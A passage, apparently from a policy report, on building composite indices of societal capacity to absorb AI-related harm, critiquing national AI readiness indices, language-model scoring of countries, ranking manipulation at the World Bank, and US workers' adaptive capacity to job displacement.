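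Participation also doesn't answer one part of the objection. If impacts depend too much on their setting to be predicted, scoring a society before a shock may be less useful than monitoring it closely afterwards, whoever chose the indicators. The case for SCAF depends on this being too pessimistic. It probably is for cyberattacks, since unpatched software is a weakness in almost any setting, but Berman and colleagues have the stronger case on the slower harms proposed as additions to SCAF, such as dependence on AI or the loss of skills.

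## How indicators are chosen and combined into a score

A *composite index* is a single score made by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators. Gandhi and colleagues did not compute one for Australia, but anyone comparing dozens of countries will probably want one. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

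The guide has ten steps. The builder defines what the index should measure, selects indicators, fills gaps in the data, examines how the indicators relate to one another, rescales them, weights and combines them, and tests whether the result is robust. The builder then traces the score back to its parts, compares it with other measures, and presents it clearly.

The definition comes first because a builder who starts from the available data will end up measuring whatever is available. The definition should also guide the weights. The OECD gives the example of gross domestic product, where economic theory supplies the weights. A car counts for more than a loaf of bread because people pay more for it. There are no market prices for comparing a national cyber-response team with hospital beds, so the builder of a capacity index has to decide how much each counts.

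### Which indicators to admit

A good indicator has a causal link to the harm, and it is clear whether a higher value is better or worse. Its data are current and comparable between countries, it does not repeat another indicator, and it is hard to manipulate. Few indicators do well on all of these criteria.

The hardest thing to establish about an indicator is often its causal link to the outcome. Countries with comprehensive early warning systems have six times lower disaster mortality, according to figures on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service. Warnings plausibly save lives because people who receive them can leave. But the same source notes that better-governed countries have more comprehensive systems, so good government may explain part of the difference. The *Methodology* of the INFORM Risk Index, which scores 191 countries on their risk of humanitarian crisis, advises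 against broad measures such as GDP per person, which do not show a government what to build.

Whether a high value on an indicator raises or lowers the score can depend on whose interests the index serves. In an OECD example, researchers moving abroad are a loss to a country worried about brain drain, but a gain to a group of countries that want their scientists to learn from each other.

Indexes disagree on whether internet penetration, the share of people who are online, should raise or lower a country's score. Gandhi and colleagues treat it as a vulnerability, so Australia's 97.1% counts against the country. INFORM counts internet users towards coping capacity. Both choices are sensible. A cyberattack on online banking does more damage where everyone banks online, but in an epidemic the same connections carry health advice to almost every household. If an index used the figure both ways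 with equal weight, the two uses would cancel out, because a country that scores *x* on capacity would score 1 − *x* on low exposure, and the average would be 0.5 for every country. It would be better to replace internet penetration with two narrower indicators, such as the share of hospitals that can work offline for a week and the share of households that an emergency alert reaches within an hour.

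*JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) cites a general guideline that data up to five years old can be used, while data ten or more years old should be replaced. More than half the data in INFORM's 2024 edition came from the previous three years. Five-year-old data is reasonable for adult literacy but much too old for the use of AI, as the Australian business surveys showed.

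Index builders usually divide indicators by population or income to make countries comparable, since a large country has more of almost everything. But shares can also mislead, so INFORM uses both the number and the percentage of people exposed to natural hazards to capture the severity of the risk in both large countries and small island nations.

Whether two indicators count the same thing twice is partly a matter of judgement. In an index of how ready firms were for online business, the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 means that two measures rise and fall together exactly. The builder could treat these as one thing measured twice and cut their weights, or as two stages of adoption that both deserve full weight. The OECD advises considering what the indicators mean as well as how they correlate. Lagüera González and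 Smallenbroek treat correlations above 0.95 as a warning sign. They also discourage putting one composite index inside another, because its components may overlap unnoticed with the other indicators. INFORM's 2024 edition contained four composite indices, including the Human Development Index, which itself includes national income.

The OECD prefers official statistics, other things being equal, because the agencies that produce them follow professional standards. This advice is hard to apply to an index that grades governments, since the official source may be the body being assessed. A ministry can gain a point by writing a response plan in a month, but it would find it harder to fake a timed exercise in which outsiders watch a hospital restore its records from backup.

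### Gaps in the data

Some gaps in the data are harmless. In INFORM's 2024 edition, five variables had figures for fewer than half the countries, but these variables covered dangers that most countries do not face, such as Ebola, so the developers could safely enter zero for the missing values.

Gaps in the data are more serious when a value is missing because of what it is, as when rich households decline to report their income. The OECD warns that no statistical test can detect this, and most methods of filling gaps assume it has not happened. A capacity index is likely to have this problem often, because a government that cannot track its unpatched computers cannot report how many it has.

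An index that averages only the indicators it has for a country implicitly assigns a value to the missing ones. INFORM had no adult literacy rate for Luxembourg in 2024, so it averaged the three other indicators of communication. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek point out that this amounts to giving Luxembourg the literacy rate of Malaysia, 95%. The error there is probably small. It would be larger for a country with excellent phone coverage and other good scores but terrible patching that went unmeasured. The OECD describes a better method, multiple imputation, which enters several plausible values in turn to show how much the final score depends on the guess.

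### Rescaling

Hospital beds per 1,000 people and the percentage of computers with current patches have different units, so the builder must rescale them before combining them. The most common method is min-max rescaling:

rescaled value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The builder rescales each indicator so that the worst country gets 0 and the best gets 1. If a high value is bad, as with infant mortality, this means subtracting the rescaled value from 1.

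Suppose the country with the fewest beds has 0.5 per 1,000 people and the one with the most has 12.5 (both limits are invented). Australia, with 2.5, scores 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17. If the builder treats 12.5 as an outlier and caps the scale at 8.5, Australia's score rises to 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25, although its number of beds hasn't changed. INFORM uses a scale from 0 to 10 and bases its limits on ten years of data, excluding extreme values so that one unusual country or year has less effect.

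A min-max score is relative, so a country that scores 1 is the best in the sample but may still be badly prepared. The Australian trial had the same baseline problem. The OECD lists measuring each country's distance from a target as an alternative. This would solve the problem if someone could defend the target, for example by working out how many beds a specified chemical attack would require.

### Weights

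In an average, a weight is part of an exchange rate between indicators, although people usually think of it as a measure of importance. The capped scale for beds covers a range of 8 beds per 1,000 people. If patching runs from 20% in the worst country to 100% in the best, then with equal weights, one extra bed per 1,000 people adds as much to the score as 10 percentage points of patching. This rate follows from the best and worst values in the sample, without anyone having chosen it. Under the uncapped scale, the same bed would add as much as less than 7 percentage points of patching.

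Most composite indices use equal weights, which are easy to explain, but the OECD cautions that they can disguise a lack of evidence about what matters. Weighting every indicator equally also favours the category with the most indicators. In SCAF, adaptive capacity would get about half the total weight because it contains roughly half of the 45 or so indicators.

Experts can use their knowledge of the subject to set the weights. In one method, each expert distributes 100 points among the indicators, and the index's builder averages the results. This works for about 10 or 12 indicators at most, because experts tend to become inconsistent when there are more. They may also give points to problems they think the government has neglected rather than to those that matter most. In another method, experts compare the indicators two at a time and state how much more important one is than the other.

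Statistical weights come from patterns in the data. Factor analysis, for example, groups indicators that rise and fall together. This avoids arguments between experts, but a correlation between two indicators does not show how much either one reduces harm. If hospital backups were uncorrelated with every other indicator, factor analysis could give them very little weight, even if they decided whether patients survived a ransomware attack. Another statistical method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights most favourable to it. This makes it hard for governments to complain of unfair treatment, but countries' scores are then based on different weights.

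The OECD tried five methods on the Technology Achievement Index, a UN index with eight indicators, using data for 23 countries. The table shows how four of the countries ranked.

| Country | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Benefit of the doubt | Experts share out points | Experts compare pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
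| Norway | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 16 |

Finland ranks first whichever method is used, but Norway's rank depends almost entirely on the choice of weights. South Korea came second when the weights came from experts' pairwise comparisons. The experts gave almost half the weight to technology exports and university enrolment, and South Korea outperformed each of its closest rivals on at least one of the two.

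### Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

The builder must also choose how to combine the weighted scores. With weights *w* that add up to 1 and rescaled scores *x*, the two usual formulas are:

arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, and the geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product.

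Two invented countries have scores for three capacities needed in an epidemic: detecting the disease, stockpiling vaccine, and getting the vaccine to people. Country A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, while Country B scores 0.65 on each.

| | Detection | Stockpile | Delivery | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Country B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

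The arithmetic mean ranks A first, and the geometric mean ranks B first. Both use the same data, so the choice between them has to depend on whether strength in one capacity can make up for weakness in another. Here B should probably come first, because vaccine protects nobody until it is delivered, and A's excellent detection does not help deliver it. If the three scores were instead for beds in public, private and military hospitals, the arithmetic mean would be better, because a patient could use a bed in any of them.

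The geometric mean still lets strengths partly offset weaknesses. A would match B's overall score if its delivery score rose from 0.3 to just 0.34, even though that is only about half of B's delivery score. Anyone who thinks no strength can replace a missing capacity needs a stricter rule, such as using the lowest score as the overall score. The World Bank uses this kind of rule for climate risk, counting people exposed to climate hazards as high-risk if they are highly vulnerable on at least one dimension, however well they do on the others.

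The choice of mean also affects what governments do. A gains equally from raising detection or delivery by 0.05 under an arithmetic mean with equal weights. Under a geometric mean, it gains about three times as much from raising delivery as from raising detection, so a government that cares about its rank has a reason to improve its weakest capacity.

### INFORM as a working model

INFORM identifies countries at risk of crises that could overwhelm their ability to respond. Its users include the UN's humanitarian office, which considers it when allocating some of its funds (Marin-Ferrer, Vernaccini and Poljansek, 2017, *Index for Risk Management INFORM Concept and Methodology Report*). The current edition dates from mid-2026. According to INFORM, the UN Development Programme took over as coordinator in January 2026, and the Joint Research Centre remains the scientific lead.

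The index has three dimensions, each scored from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. Hazard and exposure covers natural dangers, such as floods and epidemics, and armed conflict. Vulnerability covers poverty, inequality and groups such as refugees. Lack of coping capacity covers weak institutions and infrastructure. INFORM multiplies the three and takes the cube root:

risk = (hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

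A country with scores of 8, 4 and 2 has a risk score of 4, the cube root of their product, 64. Multiplying the scores makes sense because a zero on any dimension should mean zero risk. A cyclone, for example, does no harm where nobody lives. But the risk score is not an estimate of losses, because doubling the hazard score raises it by only 26%, while doubling the number of attacks on a country could double what it loses.

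The direction of the scale matters more in a geometric mean than in an arithmetic one. Suppose someone rescored countries A and B by what they lack, so that A has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and B has 0.35 on each. The geometric means are now 0.19 and 0.35, and A looks safer, although the geometric mean of their capacities had put B ahead. This happens because a geometric mean leans towards low numbers, which on a risk scale are the good ones. INFORM deals with this inside its dimensions by reversing the scores, taking the geometric mean, and then reversing the result. For two hazards scored 9 and 1, a plain geometric mean would be 3. Reversing the scores first gives about 7, so the severe hazard dominates, as the developers intended. (INFORM also adds a constant to avoid zeros, which changes the figure slightly.)

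The Philippines' risk ranking depends heavily on what goes into the index. The country ranked 46th of 191 in INFORM's 2026 edition, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (2026). In the WorldRiskIndex, a separate index of disaster risk, it ranked first of 193 because of its scattered islands and extreme weather, according to ReliefWeb's *The WorldRiskReport 2025* (2025). INFORM's 2024 edition also put the Philippines in the highest class for hazard and exposure, but in a low class for lack of coping capacity, which pulled the total down.

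Comparing editions can also mislead. The Philippines scored 5.3 in both 2024 and 2026, but it ranked joint 29th with "high" risk in 2024 and 46th with "medium" risk in 2026, which suggests that the boundary between the classes moved. When INFORM changes its method, it recalculates at least the five previous years, so the recalculated figures are better for tracking trends than those in old editions.

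### Testing whether a ranking holds

Since no set of weights is clearly correct, a builder can draw many sets at random and see how often the ranking changes. Suppose a builder comparing countries A and B randomly varies each of the three weights by up to 25% in either direction, then rescales them to add up to 1. B scores 0.65 every time because its capacities are all equal. A stays ahead in more than 98% of draws under the arithmetic mean, while B stays ahead in only about 80% under the geometric mean. The arithmetic ranking is more stable, but that is no reason to prefer it if strength in one capacity cannot make up for weakness in another.

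Lagüera González and Smallenbroek varied INFORM's weights by the same 25%, along with the method of filling gaps and the constant that INFORM adds to avoid zeros. Over 5,000 runs, the most frequent risk class differed from the published one for 17 of the 191 countries. Only nine countries' scores varied by more than one point on the 10-point scale. One was Japan, whose published score was 2.3 but ranged from 2.3 to 3.3. This is probably because Japan combines severe natural hazards with strong institutions, so its score depends heavily on how each is weighted.

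This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy to pass because it kept the same indicators throughout and never replaced the geometric mean of the three dimensions with an arithmetic one. The auditors also worked for the Joint Research Centre, INFORM's scientific lead. The OECD recommends varying the choice of indicators, the rescaling and the form of the average as well, then working out which choice causes most of the variation. An index could pass all of these tests and still measure the wrong thing. Checking for that requires comparing its scores with the losses countries actually suffer.

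### One score or a dashboard

The alternative to a composite index is a dashboard, which shows the indicators separately. The OECD describes a long dispute between "aggregators" and "non-aggregators". Aggregators argue that a single figure can measure something real and that it attracts journalists, and through them politicians, who would ignore a table of 45 rows. Non-aggregators would compile a good set of indicators but not combine them, because they consider any weighting arbitrary.

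A single score can hide what a government most needs to know. According to INFORM's *Results and data*, the global risk of humanitarian crises rose between 2016 and 2025 even though countries became better at coping. Growing exposure to hazards and greater vulnerability outweighed the improvement. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the money spent on institutions and infrastructure had been wasted.

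But a dashboard leaves the weighting to whoever uses it. A reader may give most weight to the most striking row, and an official can quote the most flattering one, as the Australian figures on government cyber security would allow. A published formula at least applies the same weights to everyone.

For AI risk, a dashboard is currently a better choice than a single score, because good weights require evidence of how much each capacity reduces harm, and there is very little of it. A developer deciding whether a model needs stronger cyber safeguards in a particular country should look at patching and backups there, and a large vaccine stockpile should not make up for poor results on either. A single score is more useful to a donor who must choose 20 countries out of 191 for a closer look. Even then, the Joint Research Centre's *Lack of coping capacity* (2020) warns that INFORM is "a simplified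 view of reality", for use alongside other sources. INFORM publishes a spreadsheet with the source data and calculation steps, so a donor who disagrees with the weights can change them and see which countries drop off the list.

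## Institutional capacity: what national AI readiness indices measure

Several organisations already score countries on how ready they are for AI. These scores mostly can't stand in for a measure of institutional capacity, meaning public bodies that notice a problem, have the power to act on it, and keep working in the meantime, because they are usually designed to measure how well a country can adopt or build AI. A government can be very good at putting AI into its hospitals and tax offices and have no plan for what to do if those systems fail.

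### The IMF index

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries as of 2023. Its four components measure digital networks, people's skills and the labour market, innovation and openness to trade, and the legal framework, which the IMF labels "regulation and ethics". The total score is the simple average of the four, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of how institutions turn AI resources into accountable capability, gives the 2023 scores as about 0.77 for the United States, 0.70 for France and 0.64 for China.

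The IMF's method note, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, describes the index as a measure of preparedness to adopt AI. The indicators fit that purpose and include fixed telephone lines, the reliability of the post, tariffs, the share of graduates in science and engineering, and how freely firms set wages. The note advises against using the scores to rank countries because several indicators record people's opinions.

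Perhaps four of the 29 rows in the list of indicators describe something that would help a country absorb harm: secure internet servers, retraining and similar labour policies, the share of people with social protection, and a row that combines government effectiveness with citizens' ability to hold the government to account. If every row counts equally within its component, social protection makes up a little over 2% of the total. Other rows could indicate either preparedness or vulnerability. For example, a country where everyone pays by phone scores higher on this index but is also more exposed to an attack on the payment system.

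The "regulation and ethics" component has only two rows, the one on government effectiveness and accountability and another on whether the legal framework adapts well to digital business. Despite the component's name, neither row records whether a country has an AI law or anyone to enforce it.

*AI readiness is a policy choice*, a World Bank article by the economist Pierre Mandon, compares each country's IMF score with the score predicted by its economic sophistication, and finds that 24 countries did better than expected. The regulation and ethics component contributed most consistently to their higher scores, so the article advises governments to start with governance and set up a dedicated AI body, as Ghana and Rwanda have done. This may be good advice, but the IMF scores don't support it, because the component doesn't measure whether a country has such a body. The IMF's link for legal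 adaptability leads to World Economic Forum data for 2017–2019, which a recently founded office could hardly have improved. The component also makes up a quarter of the total score, so countries with unusually high totals will tend to do well on it anyway.

### The Oxford index and its Resilience pillar

The Government AI Readiness Index 2025, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy Oxford Insights, comes closer to the subject. It scores 195 countries on 69 indicators. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition measures more broadly how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", so a change in a country's rank since 2024 may partly reflect the broader measure.

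The index has six pillars. Policy Capacity covers a national vision for AI and the resources and international cooperation that support it. Governance covers principles and compliance, and AI Infrastructure covers computing power and data. Public Sector Adoption covers the government's own use of AI, while Development and Diffusion covers the AI industry, skilled people and uptake in the wider economy. The sixth pillar is Resilience.

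By definition, the Resilience pillar covers how the government manages the social, economic and environmental challenges of widespread AI adoption, and whether it monitors and prepares for new risks to national safety and security. The pillar does try to score how harm is handled, but it concerns what a government does about AI. A society's ability to absorb a shock also depends on things that have little to do with AI policy, such as spare hospital beds and offline backups.

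Some of the scores suggest that the difference matters.

| Country | Overall rank | Policy Capacity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 9 | 100.00 | 82.94 |
| Finland | 18 | 80.50 | 62.00 |
| Estonia | 21 | 96.00 | 64.38 |
| Switzerland | 26 | 39.00 | 59.84 |
| Thailand | 34 | 88.00 | 37.35 |
| Latvia | 51 | 72.50 | 47.58 |
| Egypt | 52 | 100.00 | 61.14 |
| Kenya | 68 | 69.00 | 70.74 |
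| Libya | 134 | 39.00 | 47.61 |

Kenya ranks 18th in the world on Resilience, ahead of Estonia, which has spent almost two decades preparing for national-scale cyberattacks. Kenya is also the only Sub-Saharan African country in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to Iida and colleagues, and such membership may partly explain its rank. Libya, which has had rival governments for much of the past decade, scores slightly higher than Latvia. These results may be accurate for what Oxford Insights set out to measure, but they are hard to believe as estimates of which country would suffer less damage from an AI-assisted attack.

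The overall rank is a poor measure of exposure to harm, and the Resilience pillar is still more useful. Thailand ranks far above Kenya overall because of its strong public sector adoption and policy capacity, but it scores about half as much as Kenya on Resilience.

### OECD.AI, AGILE and responsible AI

The OECD launched its own index in February 2026, which it presents as a way to measure national AI capabilities and track how well governments carry out its Recommendation on AI (OECD, 2026). The index has 28 indicators, according to the OECD's foreword, and five components that follow the Recommendation's advice to governments: investment in research; an inclusive environment for AI; enabling policy; human capacity and preparation for changes in the labour market; and international cooperation. Of these, only the preparation for labour market changes is directly about absorbing a shock.

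In the scores Tran reproduces for 38 countries, the United States gets 0.87 for policy environment and France gets 0.71, against a median of 0.44. For jobs and skills, both get the median score of 0.39. A country can evidently be well ahead on policy while having an ordinary supply of people to carry it out, though Tran warns against subtracting one score from the other because they measure different things.

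The AGILE Index, from a group of Chinese researchers, measures governance more directly. It covered 14 countries when it began in February 2024 and 40 in its 2025 edition. That edition uses 43 indicators in four pillars: AI development level, governance environment, governance instruments, and governance effectiveness. The index is based on the idea that governance should keep pace with development, so a high score indicates that a country has both advanced AI and good rules and institutions to govern it. This comes closer to measuring the capacity to prevent harm than the IMF's index does, but it leaves out most of what a society needs once prevention has failed.

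The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) covers 135 countries and goes further towards measuring practice. It scores government frameworks on their existence and quality, and separately records evidence that governments have acted on them. Its companion methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), sets out 38 indicators, on subjects including safety, AI literacy and labour, and a deduction for governments that use AI systems posing unacceptable risks. The deduction is a good idea because a strong state with capable AI can itself cause harm. But it depends on documented cases, so a government that hides its surveillance well may avoid it.

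### General measures of state capacity

Political scientists and economists were trying to measure *state capacity*, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, long before anyone ranked countries on AI. The Worldwide Governance Indicators, probably the best-known attempt, combine the perceptions of experts, firms and households into six scores: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, rule of law, and control of corruption. The IMF uses two of the six in its AI index.

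The government effectiveness score may be a better indicator of a society's capacity to absorb harm than most of the AI-specific scores. An agency that pays benefits on time and keeps its experienced staff in ordinary years is likely to cope better with a crisis, whether a flood or a wave of AI-assisted fraud. But the score measures general perceptions of a whole government, so it would not show that the national cyber-response team had lost half its engineers to private firms. Perceptions can also lag years behind a real decline.

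Tax revenue as a share of GDP, an indicator listed in the Australian trial of SCAF, has the advantage of measuring something governments have done. To collect income tax, officials need to know who earns what and be able to make people pay, and those abilities are also useful in a crisis. A government that knows where its citizens live and how to reach their bank accounts can send emergency payments within days.

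Tax revenue as a share of GDP reflects political choice and natural resources as well as state capacity. Taxes come to roughly 44% of GDP in France and 25% in the United States, but that doesn't mean the American state has little more than half the capacity of the French one. Oil producers can fund large and competent agencies while taxing their citizens very little. The measure works best at the low end, since a country without oil that collects very little tax usually has a weak state.

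AI readiness tends to rise with national income, which makes it harder to tell what the new indices add. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of governance readiness as of August 2026, found that high-income countries had stronger rules, more safety research and more specialised bodies. But countries with similar overall readiness differed in independent verification, risk communication and how quickly they updated their standards. Those differences are more interesting than the totals, because an index that mostly reproduced national income would give a government no new information. Mandon's comparison with economic sophistication is a sensible way to look for such differences, though the explanation offered for the results is weak. The comparison picks out Rwanda, the only low-income country among the 24, but not the United States, whose high score is about what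 would be expected from its economy.

### From a rule to its enforcement

A rule protects people only if somebody can enforce it. Suppose a law requires every hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients to be able to switch the system off and continue by hand. An assessor could collect four kinds of evidence about this rule. The text of the law shows that the rule exists. The regulator's legal powers show whether it may inspect hospitals without notice and order a system shut down. The regulator's budget and payroll show whether it employs anyone who understands the software. Its inspection record shows how many hospitals it inspected, what it found, and whether the hospitals fixed the problems.

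Readiness indices are strongest on the first kind because laws and strategies are public documents. An assessor can check in an afternoon whether a country has an AI strategy, but may need months and a cooperative ministry to learn how many vacancies the regulator has. Tran similarly treats an official announcement as evidence of a mandate and an evaluation as evidence of how it operates. Both kinds of evidence exist for France. It scores far above the median for policy in the OECD.AI Index, and a 2025 evaluation by its national audit court found that AI had spread unevenly through the economy and public services.

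Iida and colleagues found that the AI strategies of 13 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa commit to monitoring risks, but only four describe in detail how the country would assess them. An indicator that awards a point for the commitment would score all 13 the same.

Governments could supply the missing information, but they have some control over what they reveal, so where information is scarce, an index partly measures how open a country is. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* scores central governments on their answers to a survey about strategies, oversight bodies, transparency in the use of algorithms, and actual use of AI. Germany and the United States have no scores for 2025 because they did not take part. Oxford Insights ranks China 8th but thinks its true position is higher, because outsiders can find so little information about government initiatives and deployment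 there.

Tran also proposes checking two things that the OECD, IMF and World Bank indicators in the review do not measure directly. One is whether evidence that a system is causing harm can reach someone with the authority to change it, and whether the change then happens. The other is whether a workable alternative still exists. For example, a ministry that wants to leave its cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move large datasets and retrain its staff, and it will not know whether it can keep the service running until it tries. Tran does not score any country on either measure, and selected the review's 72 sources without keeping a full search record. Still, an assessor could realistically collect evidence on both, such as a file of past complaints with their outcomes, or a test in which a public service runs for a day on a different supplier.

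The table summarises the main measures. The last column is a judgement about what their stated content supports.

| Measure | Countries | Main subject | Relevance to absorbing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF AI Preparedness Index | 174 | Conditions for adopting AI | Low, apart from a few indicators |
| Oxford Insights index | 195 | Governments' ability to use AI for public benefit | Moderate for the Resilience pillar, low for the total |
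| OECD.AI Index | 38 | Progress on the OECD's Recommendation | Low, except on jobs |
| AGILE Index | 40 | AI development and its governance | Moderate for prevention, low for recovery |
| Worldwide Governance Indicators | Over 200 | Perceived quality of government | Moderate, but not specific to AI |
| Tax revenue as a share of GDP | Most | Ability to collect money | Useful mainly for spotting weak states |

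### Scores from a language model

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) used language models to score 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems might one day have feelings and deserve moral consideration. The index takes no position on whether this will happen. The average score was 33 out of 100. The United Kingdom scored highest, at 49, partly because it already has a law and a standing committee on animal sentience.

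Rost divided readiness into six categories and wrote a marking scheme for each. Policy, for example, has four parts worth 25 points each. The models received the scheme and some background on a country and returned scores with reasons. Advisers then reviewed the results over several rounds and corrected what they thought was wrong. All 31 jurisdictions scored higher on research than on professional readiness, which measures whether doctors, lawyers, journalists and engineers have any guidance on the subject. The average was 50 for research and 17 for professional readiness. That pattern is plausible and probably more reliable than the ranking.

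The main gains are lower cost and greater consistency. One small non-profit applied the same criteria to 31 jurisdictions and could repeat the exercise when laws change. It also published the scheme and the scores, so others can check them more fully than many expert panels allow.

The scores need checking because they vary between runs. For the 15 jurisdictions that the models scored at least three times, the standard deviation between runs averaged 4.4 points. The Netherlands' scores ranged from 30.4, which is near Brazil's score, to 50.3, which is above the UK's published score. Rost reasonably advises readers to rely on broad bands of readiness and treat the ranking within each band as indicative. Even the bands are less stable than the paper suggests. It reports that the United States stayed in the same band in every run, but the lowest American score was 38.5 and the band starts at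 40.

The totals also seem inconsistent with the category scores. Applying the published weights to Sweden's published category scores gives 33.0, but its published total is 36.25. Rost attributes such differences to rounding, but rounding each category to a whole number can change the total by at most half a point.

It is harder to tell whether the models scored what the marking scheme asked for. China received the joint fourth-highest score for institutional engagement with AI sentience because it requires AI ethics committees, although Rost says these committees deal with security, competitiveness and social stability. China therefore got credit for bodies that might take up the subject later. Scores in all six categories also rise and fall together, and a single underlying factor accounts for 71% of the variation. This may be because well-run countries are better at all six, or because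 the models favour some countries in general and score them higher in every category, a bias also found in people.

Several checks would help separate these explanations. Human specialists could score a sample of countries without seeing the model's answers, as Rost plans for the next edition. Models from different developers could score the same documents, with the country's name removed where possible. Each point should come with a supporting passage from a law or report, so that reviewers can check it. Rost cites research in which language models agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, but that research tested how well they compared chatbot answers, a very different task from judging whether a ministry functions. The B− that Claude gave Australia's emergency plan in the SCAF trial needs the same checks.

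### Pressure on rankings

Critics say country rankings reward strategies and showpiece institutions, because governments can produce these quickly and assessors can count them easily. The Oxford scores for Policy Capacity give this criticism some support. The four countries with the maximum score of 100 are Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom. Switzerland gets 39, the same as Libya. Switzerland's federal government is not known for struggling to design or carry out policy, so the score presumably depends heavily on having a formal national AI programme. Iida and colleagues also credit Jamaica's new AI strategy with strengthening its readiness in the year it rose from 122nd to 99th.

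A government that chases a higher index score may neglect work that earns no points. An AI office launched with a minister present will get noticed, while funding for hospital backups probably won't. The office may prove valuable, but its existence is weak evidence of institutional capacity until it has done something.

The more serious danger is that governments or publishers interfere with the numbers. The documented case is the World Bank's Doing Business, an annual ranking of how easy countries' rules made it to run a business. The 2018 edition ranked China 78th, but a late draft had ranked it 85th, according to a 2021 report by WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired to investigate. Bank leaders, who were seeking more capital from member governments at the time, had pressed the team to find ways to raise China's position, and the team changed Chinese data on starting a business, obtaining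 credit and paying taxes. The investigators also found irregularities in the 2020 edition's data for Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan. The altered data had lowered Azerbaijan from 28th to 34th.

Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and head of the IMF by the time of the report, disputed its account of her role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter and kept her in post. The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021.

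The news article *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that the country had reached 49th in the Oxford ranking. The scores were wrong, and when Oxford Insights replaced them in January 2026, the Philippines moved to 43rd, South Korea from 8th to 5th, and Taiwan from 26th to 31st. The corrected report still describes the Philippines as rising seven places, although the new rank would make it thirteen. Nothing in the report suggests outside pressure, and Oxford Insights acknowledged the error and released the full data. But a processing mistake moved countries about as far as the tampering at the World Bank did, where China's disputed gain was seven places, and this is a good reason not to read much into a change of a few places.

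Commercial ties create another risk. The World Bank earned fees for advising some governments on the reforms that Doing Business measured. Oxford Insights also works with many of the governments it ranks, as its chief executive says in the report, and it invites countries to submit evidence for the next edition. Both practices can give Oxford Insights better information, but they also make it important that someone without such ties can recalculate the scores.

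The defence of rankings is that they draw attention to dull subjects and create a reason to collect data. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) describes AI indexes as a response to the need for measures that can inform decisions. Without them, there would be much less comparable information on, for example, which African countries have a method for assessing AI risk. A low rank can also start an argument inside a government that a technical report would not. Doing Business had this effect in Russia, which made it official policy in 2012 to climb from 120th to 20th place within six years and reached 28th in the last edition. Some of the reforms behind that rise made it easier to register a company or get an electricity connection, which helped Russian firms regardless of the ranking's quality.

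This is a stronger reason to publish the data than to publish the ranks. A publisher could release each country's indicators, with the documents behind them, and let governments compare themselves with countries of similar income, as Mandon recommends. That would keep most of the benefit and reduce the incentive to tamper. Some incentive would remain, because newspapers and ministries could still rank the countries themselves, as people have done with the IMF's index against the IMF's advice.

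## Economic capacity: what labour-market data show

A country could lose a million jobs to AI and suffer fairly little if most of the workers soon found similar jobs and had money to live on in the meantime. Readiness indices mostly leave out the conditions this depends on, but economists have studied them for decades among people who lost jobs for other reasons.

*Exposure* to AI is the share of a job's tasks that AI can do or greatly speed up. It does not predict job loss, since a worker who finishes some tasks faster may do more of the others. A worker's capacity to absorb job loss depends on their savings, age, transferable skills and other jobs nearby, and on public support such as unemployment insurance and retraining. Legal secretaries and web designers in the United States have similar exposure, at 75% and 68%, but the designers are much better placed to find other work.

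### How the American scores work

Those figures come from *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), in which Manning and Aguirre of the Centre for the Governance of AI scored 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of the US workforce. They use "adaptive capacity" to describe workers' own circumstances, whereas in SCAF the term covers policies and other long-term measures.

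The study used seven data sources. Two Census Bureau surveys supply savings and ages, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) supplies current employment and growth projections to 2034. The Labor Department's O\*NET database rates how important each skill and activity is in each job. The data firm Lightcast supplies employment by area, and earlier research supplies the exposure scores. The capacity score has four components.

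*Savings* are the median wealth in the occupation, minus unsecured debts and not counting homes, businesses or vehicles. People with savings can search for longer instead of taking the first job they find. Danish households that lost a job cut their spending by only 30% of the lost income, partly because they drew on savings. There is less evidence that money leads to a better job. In one study, severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened the search but made no meaningful difference to later wages.

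*Skill transferability* measures how closely an occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones. Past research found that workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable had 1–4% smaller earnings losses after displacement.

*Local job density* is the number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation live. A Swedish study found it among the best predictors of how much displaced workers lose. After American plant closures, workers in denser areas were also less likely to have to change occupation.

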